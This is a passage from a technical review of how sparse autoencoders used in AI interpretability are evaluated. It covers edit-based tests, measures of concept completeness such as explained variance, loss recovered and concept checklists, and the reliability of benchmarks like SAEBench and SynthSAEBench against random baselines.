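The adjusted matching scores still tended to rise with dictionary size, but the responses to edits often got worse. The clearest case was the TopK SAE on CLIP vectors of birds. Its matching score rose up to 2,048 latents, while its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, both scores improved at first. Beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 latents, the matching scores levelled off, but TAPAScore declined for the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

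One possible reason is that a larger dictionary has more latents for particular settings, such as a tennis court, and some of these predict an object's label well without depending on the object. Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE corrects for chance matches but not for real associations between an object and its setting. Splitting may also contribute, because three latents cover less of a concept when each is narrower.

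The pattern has exceptions. For JumpReLU SAEs on CLIP, TAPAScore was fairly stable for birds and declined only at 4,096 latents for scenes. For Matryoshka SAEs, it was lower overall but kept improving up to 2,048 latents on scenes. With DINOv2, the declines were generally milder, and the Matryoshka SAE had its best TAPAScore for birds at the largest sizes. For birds on CLIP, the matching scores of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs stopped rising at 512 and 256 latents, respectively, and then fell. TAPAScore followed a similar course.

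Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. This advice may not carry over to SAEs on language models, which are usually much wider and train on far more data. In the bird dataset, some designs' reconstruction error on new images rose with dictionary size, which suggests that the larger SAEs were overfitting.

More generally, a matching score can't replace an intervention. Across all the SAEs tested on CLIP, better matching correlated with a higher TAPAScore for birds. For scenes, the correlation was close to zero with FBMP and negative when each attribute had only one latent.

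### How the whole set of active latents changes

TAPAScore tracks only the latents matched to labelled attributes. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, instead look at all latents active on a word. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if each latent stands for a property, describing a shovel as yellow should add latents for yellow and keep those for shovel.

They took 200 nouns and added up to five compatible adjectives to each, in the frame "This is a yellow shovel." With *A*<sub>0</sub> for the set of latents active on the noun without adjectives and *A*<sub>k</sub> for the set active on the noun after *k* adjectives, the share of lost latents is

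$$R_k = \frac{|A_0 \setminus A_k|}{|A_0|}$$

If 50 latents are active on "shovel" alone and 35 of them are still active on "shovel" after "yellow", the share lost is 30%. The measured losses were typically between 20% and 60%, and they grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The main results come from the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar trends.

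SAEs can pass this test in principle. On synthetic vectors with known true features, sufficiently wide SAEs activated nearly the same latents for two features together as for each separately. A TopK SAE can't do this because its number of active latents is fixed, so each new one displaces another.

Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers and found that up to about 60% of the lost latents had been active there. Where these latents disappeared, about 80% had values near the activation threshold rather than strongly negative ones. The information may therefore have faded after the model used it in earlier layers, or the latents may have fallen just short of the threshold.

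Bolik and colleagues don't think interference between similar directions is enough to explain losses this large. Absorption is another possible explanation, since a latent for yellow tools could replace the one for tools. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern.

The losses don't prove that the SAEs are faulty, because an adjective changes more than a phrase's meaning. It also puts a different word directly before the noun and may change which words are likely to follow, and both are useful for the model to encode. Edits that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, would help separate these effects from changes to the concept, but the experiment covers only adjectives.

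Either way, the set of active latents isn't a stable list of an object's properties, so someone who uses a particular latent to find texts about shovels may miss many that describe the shovel in more detail. In another experiment, Bolik and colleagues measured the similarity of two words by how many active latents they share. This measure recovered human categories such as birds no better than comparing the activation vectors directly, and it hardly reflected which members of a category people consider typical.

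### Which of these tests need labels

The tests differ in how much somebody must know about the concepts beforehand:

| Test | What it needs | Possible without concept labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and selectivity of steering | Labelled texts to choose latents and train probes | No |
| Additivity of two steered latents | The same, if the effects are measured on concepts | Yes, with next-token scores as the output |
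| Cause and isolation scores | Entities with known attributes | No |
| Comparison with a reference dictionary | Attribute values for every prompt | Only the search for edits, if pairs of prompts exist |
| FBMP and TAPAScore | Labelled images and edited pairs | No |
| Loss of active latents | Phrases that differ in a known way | Yes |

Selectivity also has a rough substitute that needs no labels. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) steers a latent and measures how consistent the direction of the effect is across contexts, and how many other latents change and by how much. Simple statistics of a latent partly predict both the consistency and the changes in other latents before any steering, but which statistics are useful depends on the model and the SAE.

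Counting changes in other latents doesn't distinguish unwanted side effects from expected consequences. For example, steering a latent for a city's country should also change latents for its language and continent. This method can identify latents that affect unusually many others, but a person still has to decide whether those effects are a fault.

Edited inputs can substitute for missing labels because whoever makes the edit knows what changed. A language or image model could produce edits for concepts that nobody has annotated, but the edits need checking. In the study by Klotz and colleagues, human reviewers rejected 36% of the 2,504 edited scenes that an automatic classifier had accepted, mostly because part of the object was still there.

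## Estimating what the set of concepts leaves out

Steering and edited inputs test the latents that an SAE has, but they can't reveal which concepts it lacks. Researchers who study this question of concept completeness compare an SAE with four different targets:

- the variance of the activation vectors
- the information in those vectors that the model uses to produce its output
- the concepts that a person could name and look for
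- the concepts that nobody has thought of

An SAE can do well on one target and badly on another. It may reproduce nearly all the variance but lose a rare detail that determines an answer. Or it may preserve that detail without having a latent for it, because several latents for other concepts carry the information together. Anyone with access to the model and the SAE can measure how well the SAE preserves variance and the information the model uses. Checking coverage of nameable concepts also requires a list of them, and there is only indirect evidence about concepts nobody has thought of.

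### Explained variance

For *N* activation vectors *x*<sub>n</sub> with mean *x̄* and reconstructions *x̂*<sub>n</sub>, the explained variance is

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and using the mean as the reconstruction of every vector scores 0.

Explained variance weights each concept by its share of the total variance, which is tiny for rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance there. Its share of the total is then about one in ten million. An SAE that misses 10,000 such concepts could still explain 99.9% of the variance. In synthetic data with known true features, SAEs have reached high explained variance while missing most of the features.

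Explained variance can also change very little when the dictionary grows, so it can miss what the additional latents represent. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that summarise satellite images. With 16 active latents per vector, increasing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 latents changed explained variance by less than 0.01.

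### Loss recovered

To test whether an SAE preserves the information a model uses, researchers replace the activation vector with its reconstruction and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then measure the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. For comparison, they also measure the loss after ablation, which removes the activation altogether, for example by setting it to zero. The share of loss recovered is

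$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 10 after ablation. The loss recovered is (10 − 3.2) / (10 − 3.0) = 0.97. This figure is high mostly because the model does so badly without any activation. If a milder ablation, such as substituting the mean activation, gave a loss of 5, the same SAE would score only 0.90.

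The rise of 0.2 in the loss is more informative, and it may reflect a large drop in ability. It lowers the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token by 18%. The loss could rise evenly across tokens, or by 10 on one token in fifty and not at all on the rest. Gao and colleagues suggest translating the loss into training compute. With their SAE of 16 million latents inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

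A rise in loss doesn't always mean a concept is missing, since the reconstruction may also distort the activations in ways that disturb later layers. Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Other researchers later replaced the random changes with changes along the difference between two real activation vectors, and the gap disappeared. How much an error raises the loss therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

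### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how well a classifier could do its task with nothing but a given set of concepts. Each concept is a direction in activation space. Their method has three steps:

1. For each part of an input, such as a patch of an image, measure how closely its activation vector matches each concept direction. Set weak matches to zero and rescale the rest.
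2. Train a small network *g* to turn these concept scores back into activation vectors.
3. Run the rest of the classifier, *h*, on the result and measure its accuracy.

With *v*(*x*) for the concept scores of input *x*, *f* for the whole classifier, *y* for the correct label and *a*<sub>r</sub> for the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max h(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max f(x)\big] - a_r}$$

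The supremum means the score uses the best possible *g*. A score of 1 means the concepts allow the same accuracy as the full activations, and 0 means accuracy no better than guessing.

Four concepts reached a score of 0.97 on a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier's accuracy was 90%, so if guessing gives 50%, the four concepts are enough for about 89% accuracy. Two of them captured negative wording, one captured enthusiastic praise, and one seemed to concern the plot. The classifier may well encode much more about a review, but four directions are nearly enough to choose between two answers. The same four concepts would score far lower on a model that had to continue the review.

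The score also doesn't indicate how many concepts are missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that checks whether an odd number of *m* independent yes-or-no concepts are present. The full set of *m* concepts scores 1. If any one is missing, the best possible accuracy is 50%, so the score falls to 0 even if the set contains 99 of 100 concepts. By contrast, if two concepts always carry the same information, removing one of them leaves the score at 1.

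### From reconstruction error to lost output

The completeness score compares predictions with the correct labels, so it can't distinguish a concept set that reproduces the model's mistakes from one that makes different mistakes. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare with the model's own outputs instead. They define the model completeness error (MCE) as the smallest average difference from those outputs that any function of the concepts could achieve. They prove that

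$$\mathrm{MCE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L \cdot \mathrm{RE}$$

Here RE is the average reconstruction error of the activation vectors. FE is the average change in output when the reconstruction replaces the original, and *L* is the largest factor by which the rest of the model can amplify a change in its input. All averages are root mean squares. The left inequality holds because running the rest of the model on the reconstruction is one of the functions that the MCE ranges over.

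The bound is loose in practice. Kůr and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with five kinds of autoencoder. The actual change in output was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at a slightly earlier point. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the output, while *L* describes the direction that affects it most. Estimating *L* in the middle of a deep model would require multiplying the limits of all later layers, which would probably make the bound much looser.

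This theorem gives an upper limit on how much of the model's output the concepts fail to determine on a given set of inputs, but not on the number of concepts without a latent. All three errors are zero for the raw activation vector, even though its entries are usually polysemantic.

### How predictable the unexplained remainder is

The part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct may contain concepts that a larger SAE would learn, or structure that SAEs can't represent at all. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the two in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map *B* that predicts the error from the original activation vector, and called whatever the map couldn't predict the nonlinear error *n*(*x*):

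$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + n(x)$$

A concept missing from the SAE tends to leave an error that a linear map can predict from *x*. Suppose that *x* = *z*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>, where the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the SAE has learned only *a*<sub>1</sub>. The error is then *z*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>, which a linear map can predict exactly because *z*<sub>2</sub> is the dot product of *a*<sub>2</sub> and *x*. Under superposition the directions overlap, so the prediction is only approximate.

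Predictable SAE error doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE has missed a sparse concept. If the model has dense, noise-like activity along some directions and the SAE ignores those directions, the resulting error is just as predictable, even though there is no sparse concept to find.

Engels and colleagues fitted the maps on 150,000 activation vectors and tested them on another 97,000. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

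### What persists as SAEs grow

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, SAEs with more latents but the same L0 left less variance unexplained, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same size. For example, a small SAE might leave 20% of the variance unexplained, half of it linearly predictable, while a larger SAE leaves 15%. If the nonlinear error stays at 10% of the variance, the linearly predictable part falls from 10% to 5%, which is a third of the larger SAE's error. Only the predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows, so Engels and colleagues infer that this part contains the concepts a larger SAE would learn.

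If the trend continued, making SAEs wider would never remove the nonlinear error, though Engels and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but they had few SAEs to compare there. Allowing more active latents also reduced it. Their fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some of the predictable error might also remain in very wide SAEs.

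Several experiments support treating the linear and nonlinear parts of an SAE's error as different. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher in automated interpretation. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear error could still contain some missing concepts.

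The nonlinear error also affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, Gemma's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. An SAE can therefore lose information that affects the output and that adding more latents may never recover.

Large and small SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. An auditor can therefore use a small SAE to find texts that a much larger one will probably reconstruct badly too.

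### Whether the encoder is to blame

Some of the remaining error may come from the SAE's encoder. A standard encoder computes all latents in one pass, which works well only if the decoder directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. Engels and colleagues kept the decoders of existing SAEs but used a slower search to choose the active latents for each vector. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

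Training the decoder and a better encoder together can make a larger difference. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE whose encoder picks the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. On images of handwritten digits, with ten active latents per image, this SAE's reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, while that of four standard designs stopped improving.

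This suggests that an error that persists in wider SAEs can come from the one-pass encoder rather than from something unlearnable in the data. The two results are compatible because Engels and colleagues improved the encoder only after training the decoder with a one-pass encoder. But Costa and colleagues ran their main experiments on raw images of digits instead of a language model's activations, so their results can't show how much of the nonlinear error in Gemma a better encoder would remove.

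### A checklist of things the model knows

Measures of error are hard to translate into missing concepts. One can instead take a closed family of concepts that the model demonstrably knows and count how many have a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at Anthropic with three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The test has four steps:

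1. Give the model a short phrase that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. Find the five most active latents on the last token.
3. Have Claude write a description of each from the texts that activate it.
4. Have a person judge whether any of the descriptions presents the concept, or a part of it, as the latent's main subject.

Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But even in the largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, leaving roughly 13 for which they found none. Larger SAEs covered more concepts. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing similar in the corresponding part of the smallest.

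A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The test can also overlook a latent that is active on the borough's name but not among the top five, or one with a poor description. It can also overstate coverage, because it counts a latent for only part of a concept as a success. A model that can list the boroughs may not encode each one at the layer and token that the test examines.

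### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Whether a concept had a latent depended strongly on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with single-word names and counted how often each name occurred in a sample resembling the SAE's training data.

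In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. Live latents are those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, leaving about 12 million, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have a 50% chance. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent were nearly the same for the three SAEs.

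This fits Peng and colleagues' recovery principle that larger SAEs recover a growing share of atoms, starting with the most common. It also gives a rough idea of what complete coverage would take. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion live latents. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the SAE would also need proportionally more training text.

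A missing latent is more surprising for a common concept than for a rare one, and deserves a closer look. The concept frequencies come from searching for each concept's name, so every use of "lead" counts as a mention of the metal. The SAE's training data also closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in one from the effect of its frequency in the other.

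### A checklist on which the raw vectors win

A checklist result is hard to interpret without knowing how other representations score on the same list. Benson and colleagues provide such a comparison in their satellite study. One of the models they studied, AlphaEarth, assigns 64 numbers to every 10-metre square of land. They trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active per square, and compared the latents with 14 published maps of things like land cover, roads and soil types. The maps contained 159 classes that occurred often enough to test.

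For each latent and class, they computed the AUROC, here the probability that the latent is more active on a random square of the class than on a random other square. They then took the larger of this value and 1 minus it, so a latent that switches *off* for a class also counts. With AUROC<sup>±</sup> for the result, coverage at a threshold τ is the number of classes *c* that at least one latent *z*<sub>j</sub> separates well enough:

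$$\mathrm{UCov}_\tau = \Big|\big\{c : \max_j \mathrm{AUROC}^{\pm}(z_j; c) \ge \tau\big\}\Big|$$

The table gives the results for AlphaEarth, with explained variance for comparison. PCA keeps all 64 components here, so it loses no information, just like the raw vector.

| Representation | Explained variance | Classes covered, τ = 0.60 | Classes covered, τ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | 100% | 151 | 147 |
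| PCA | 100% | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 97% | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 97% | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 93% | 111 | 87 |
| SAE with a fixed random decoder | 78% | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | not reported | 120 | 88 |

The raw vector covered 151 of the 159 classes and the trained SAEs between 111 and 146, so coverage alone doesn't favour a sparse code. The advantage of the SAEs was that their latents were more selective. When Benson and colleagues sorted most of the classes into 20 broader groups, a typical entry of the raw vector separated classes belonging to 12 groups, while 88% of the Matryoshka SAE's live latents separated classes belonging to at most one.

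An SAE can also explain more variance than another but cover fewer classes. The ReLU SAE explained 93% of the variance but covered fewer classes than the SAE with a random decoder, which explained 78%. Even an untrained random dictionary covered 120 classes, or 75% of the list, so 75% coverage on a checklist may be no better than a random dictionary would achieve. Each coverage figure comes from one training run, so small differences, such as 140 against 129 classes, are uncertain.

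### Why sparse codes lose on this test

The threshold is hard on sparse latents. If a latent is active on a share *p* of a class and never elsewhere, it wins the comparison whenever it is active and ties otherwise. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

A latent has to be active on at least 20% of a class to reach an AUROC of 0.60. Suppose an SAE divides forest equally among six latents for different regions. Each latent reaches an AUROC of only 0.58, so forest counts as missing even though the six together detect it perfectly.

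Three of the Matryoshka latents for woody vegetation divide the class in this way, with one most active in the wet tropics, one in dry savannas and one in northern conifer forests. Some of the classes that the SAEs appear to lack may therefore be split across several latents rather than missing. Testing small sets of latents, as Klotz and colleagues do with bird attributes, would help distinguish split classes from missing ones. But larger sets are also more likely to match a class by chance, so the random dictionaries would need the same test.

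In the same study, about 80% of the live Matryoshka latents didn't reach the 0.65 threshold for any of the broader groups. Most are probably too narrow, but some may represent real properties of the land that none of the maps show, and others may represent nothing a person would name. We can't distinguish these cases with a list of concepts, because it includes only those that somebody chose to map.

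### Concept bottleneck models as a partial list

A concept bottleneck model provides another kind of reference list. It predicts a set of labelled concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. When it is built on an existing vision model, each labelled concept corresponds to a direction in that model's activation space. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) check whether an SAE's decoder directions can reproduce these concept directions.

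For each concept direction *v*<sub>i</sub>, they search for a combination of decoder directions *d*<sub>j</sub> that comes close to it. The weights α<sub>ij</sub> can't be negative, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero. Coverage compares the squared length of these approximations with that of the originals:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{\sum_i \big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, d_j \big\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

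They also fit a linear map that predicts the bottleneck model's concept values from the SAE's latents, and report its *R*², the share of variance it explains. The table compares trained and untrained TopK SAEs on images from a dataset of birds and from ImageNet, a large general collection.

| Vision model and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | *R*², trained | *R*², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
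| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The untrained SAEs have far higher coverage. Random directions are spread throughout the space, so a few of them can usually combine to approximate any given direction. For example, three evenly spaced directions reach every point in a plane, while two directions 10 degrees apart reach only the narrow wedge between them. A trained SAE's directions are more concentrated, so they reach less of the space. Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge that high coverage isn't sufficient. These results also make it doubtful that a difference in coverage between two trained SAEs is informative.

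*R*² is higher for the trained SAEs, clearly on ImageNet but only slightly on birds. An untrained SAE still scores 0.85, so random latents retain much of the information about labelled concepts. A high *R*² also doesn't require any single latent to match a concept, since the linear map can combine hundreds of latents.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better agreement with the labelled concepts. Rocchi and colleagues also tested an SAE with a step-by-step encoder like the one by Costa and colleagues. On birds, it had the lowest *R*² of six designs for all three vision models they used.

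Poor agreement with the bottleneck model counts against an SAE, but good agreement supports the SAE only for the concepts on the list. As Rocchi and colleagues point out, those concepts reflect the choices and biases of the people who labelled them. If the bottleneck model has learned to recognise a beak shape by the habitat in the background, an SAE could lose points for correctly separating the two.

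### Why there is a lower bound but no upper bound

A checklist gives the clearest lower bound on the number of missing latents. If the model has concepts for 32 boroughs and the test finds no latent for 13 of them, the dictionary lacks latents for at least 13 concepts, unless the test missed some. To support this claim, the auditor should look beyond the most active latents and check whether several narrow ones together cover the concept.

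A rise in loss or a low completeness score can show that the SAE has lost information the model uses, but neither can be converted into a number of missing concepts. Both can also exaggerate what is missing. The rise in loss includes distortion, and a better-trained network *g* might have achieved a higher completeness score with the same concepts.

To find missing concepts that nobody has thought of, researchers can train another SAE and look for latents that the first one lacks. Leask and colleagues identified new latents in a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one, while Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the reconstruction error. If a new latent represents a recognisable concept, and no latent or small group of latents in the first SAE does, the first SAE missed that concept. Counting these concepts gives a lower bound on the number missing without a prepared list, but the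 count excludes any that the second SAE also missed.

Reconstruction error can't give an upper bound on the number of missing concepts, because there is no limit to how many a given amount of error can represent. Rarer concepts contribute less to the variance and the loss, so even a very small error is compatible with many missing rare concepts. A concept that never occurs in the test data contributes nothing. Even a perfect reconstruction can contain a concept that has no latent of its own.

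A checklist could be used to estimate the total if its entries were a random sample of everything the model encodes. Nobody knows how to draw such a sample, and in practice people list concepts that are common and easy to label. The relation between frequency and dictionary size comes closest to a general estimate, because it predicts how likely a concept is to have a latent before anyone looks for it. But Templeton and colleagues established it for concepts like chemical elements and fruits, whose names a program can count. We can't measure how often a concept such as an intention to deceive occurs by searching for words, so we can't use the relation to predict whether an SAE should have a latent for it.

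## Testing the measures against known answers and random baselines

Some of the measures described so far have given good scores to untrained dictionaries. In the satellite study by Benson and colleagues, an untrained random dictionary covered three quarters of the labelled classes. When Klotz and colleagues scored an untrained SAE, its average monosemanticity score was almost the same as a trained SAE's. A measure therefore needs testing before anyone uses it to judge an SAE.

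A trustworthy measure should meet four conditions. On tests where researchers know the true features, better SAEs should score higher. Null baselines should score low. The score should barely change when researchers repeat the evaluation on the same SAE with a new random seed, which determines choices such as which texts enter the test. The gap in scores between good and poor dictionaries should clearly exceed the measure's noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, adds that scores should rise as an SAE trains, and that changing an arbitrary test setting should not reverse the measure's ranking of SAEs.

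### SAEBench and its eight scores

Most of the tests concern SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues that researchers usually report when they propose a new SAE design. It has eight scores:

| Group | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretation | How well a description predicts a latent's activity |
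| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents predict a labelled concept |
| Concept detection | Absorption | How much first-letter information sits outside the main letter latents |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one attribute of an entity and no others |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and nothing else |
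| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether zeroing a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether zeroing the latents for one class leaves other classes intact |

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs and found that different scores often rank them differently. At the usual sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight scores, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better. When the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the scores for loss recovered and automated interpretation generally improved, but those for absorption and SCR got worse for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the scores into one number because the weights would be arbitrary.

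### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

SAEBench introduced SCR and TPP, which both set latents to zero and measure the effect on probes. This is stricter than steering because strengthening a few latents can change a model's output even if many others also carry the concept, but removing a concept by zeroing requires zeroing every latent that carries it.

For SCR, suppose that every doctor in a set of biographies is a man and everyone else is a woman. A probe that learns to recognise doctors from this set may really be detecting gender. The test has three steps:

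1. Find the *N* latents whose average activity differs most between men and women.
2. Set them to zero and measure the probe's accuracy on biographies in which profession and gender are independent.
3. Compare the result with the accuracy of the same probe before zeroing, and with that of a probe trained on unbiased biographies.

The score is the share of the gap that zeroing closes:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{zeroed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

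If the biased probe is right 70% of the time, the unbiased one 95%, and zeroing raises the biased probe to 80%, the score is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40.

TPP starts with one probe for each of *m* classes, such as four professions. For each class *i*, the test zeroes the *N* latents that matter most to that class's probe. With Δ<sub>ij</sub> for the resulting drop in the accuracy of probe *j*, the score is

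$$\mathrm{TPP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\Delta_{ii} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Delta_{ij}\Big)$$

If zeroing costs each class's own probe 20 percentage points and every other probe 2, the score is 0.18.

Both scores are low if a concept is spread across more than *N* latents, or if the *N* latents also represent other concepts. They therefore mix compactness with disentanglement, and they depend on *N*, which SAEBench varies up to 500.

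### SynthSAEBench

To check a measure against the truth, researchers need data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activation vectors built from 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. The features' directions start out random, and an optimiser then adjusts them to reduce their overlap. On average, the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

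A program generates each vector in four steps:

1. Choose the active features. Feature *i* has a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, which ranges from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. The program draws a normally distributed number for each feature and activates the feature if the number exceeds Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This threshold is 0.25 for the most common feature and 3.29 for the rarest. The numbers are weakly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
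2. Draw a strength for each active feature, with a mean of 5 for the most common and 4 for the rarest.
3. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which every parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, no two children of the same parent can be active at once, and a child's strength grows with its parent's.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, add up the results, and add a fixed offset.

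An average vector has about 34 active features. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs on language models presumably also have too few latents.

The benchmark has two main scores based on the true features. The first, an MCC, pairs each decoder direction with a different true direction and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. The second treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector of its most similar true feature and averages the detectors' F1, so it mainly tests when the latents are active. Both scores measure how well the latents match true features, but neither counts missing features. An SAE with 4,096 latents could therefore score 1 on both while representing only a quarter of the features.

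Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained. Probes trained with labels on the same vectors averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained the information in a form a linear classifier can use.

Matching pursuit SAEs, the design by Costa and colleagues whose encoder picks latents one at a time, had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. When the same number of features shared fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose while their MCC and F1 fell, apparently because the more flexible encoder exploits chance overlaps between directions. Explained variance can therefore mislead even on data that fit the SAE's assumptions, which is a reason for caution about the better reconstruction that Costa and colleagues reported.

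### Good reconstruction with few features recovered

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. The synthetic data had 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. The features were independent, and about 20 were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

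When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the TopK SAE's fixed number of active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

They then let the features' probabilities vary over more than four orders of magnitude, which is closer to what people see in real SAEs. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

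The test shows that an SAE can reach an explained variance of 0.71 while missing more than 90% of the features. The test's percentages are not estimates for real SAEs. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a direction and its nearest neighbour have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.36, more than twice the figure for SynthSAEBench.

SynthSAEBench is less useful for ranking designs. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest recovery of the four designs Korznikov and colleagues tested on it, but the highest in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The two teams used different training settings and scored recovery somewhat differently, and either difference could explain the reversal.

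### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues built null baselines by keeping part of an SAE close to random during training:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
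- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

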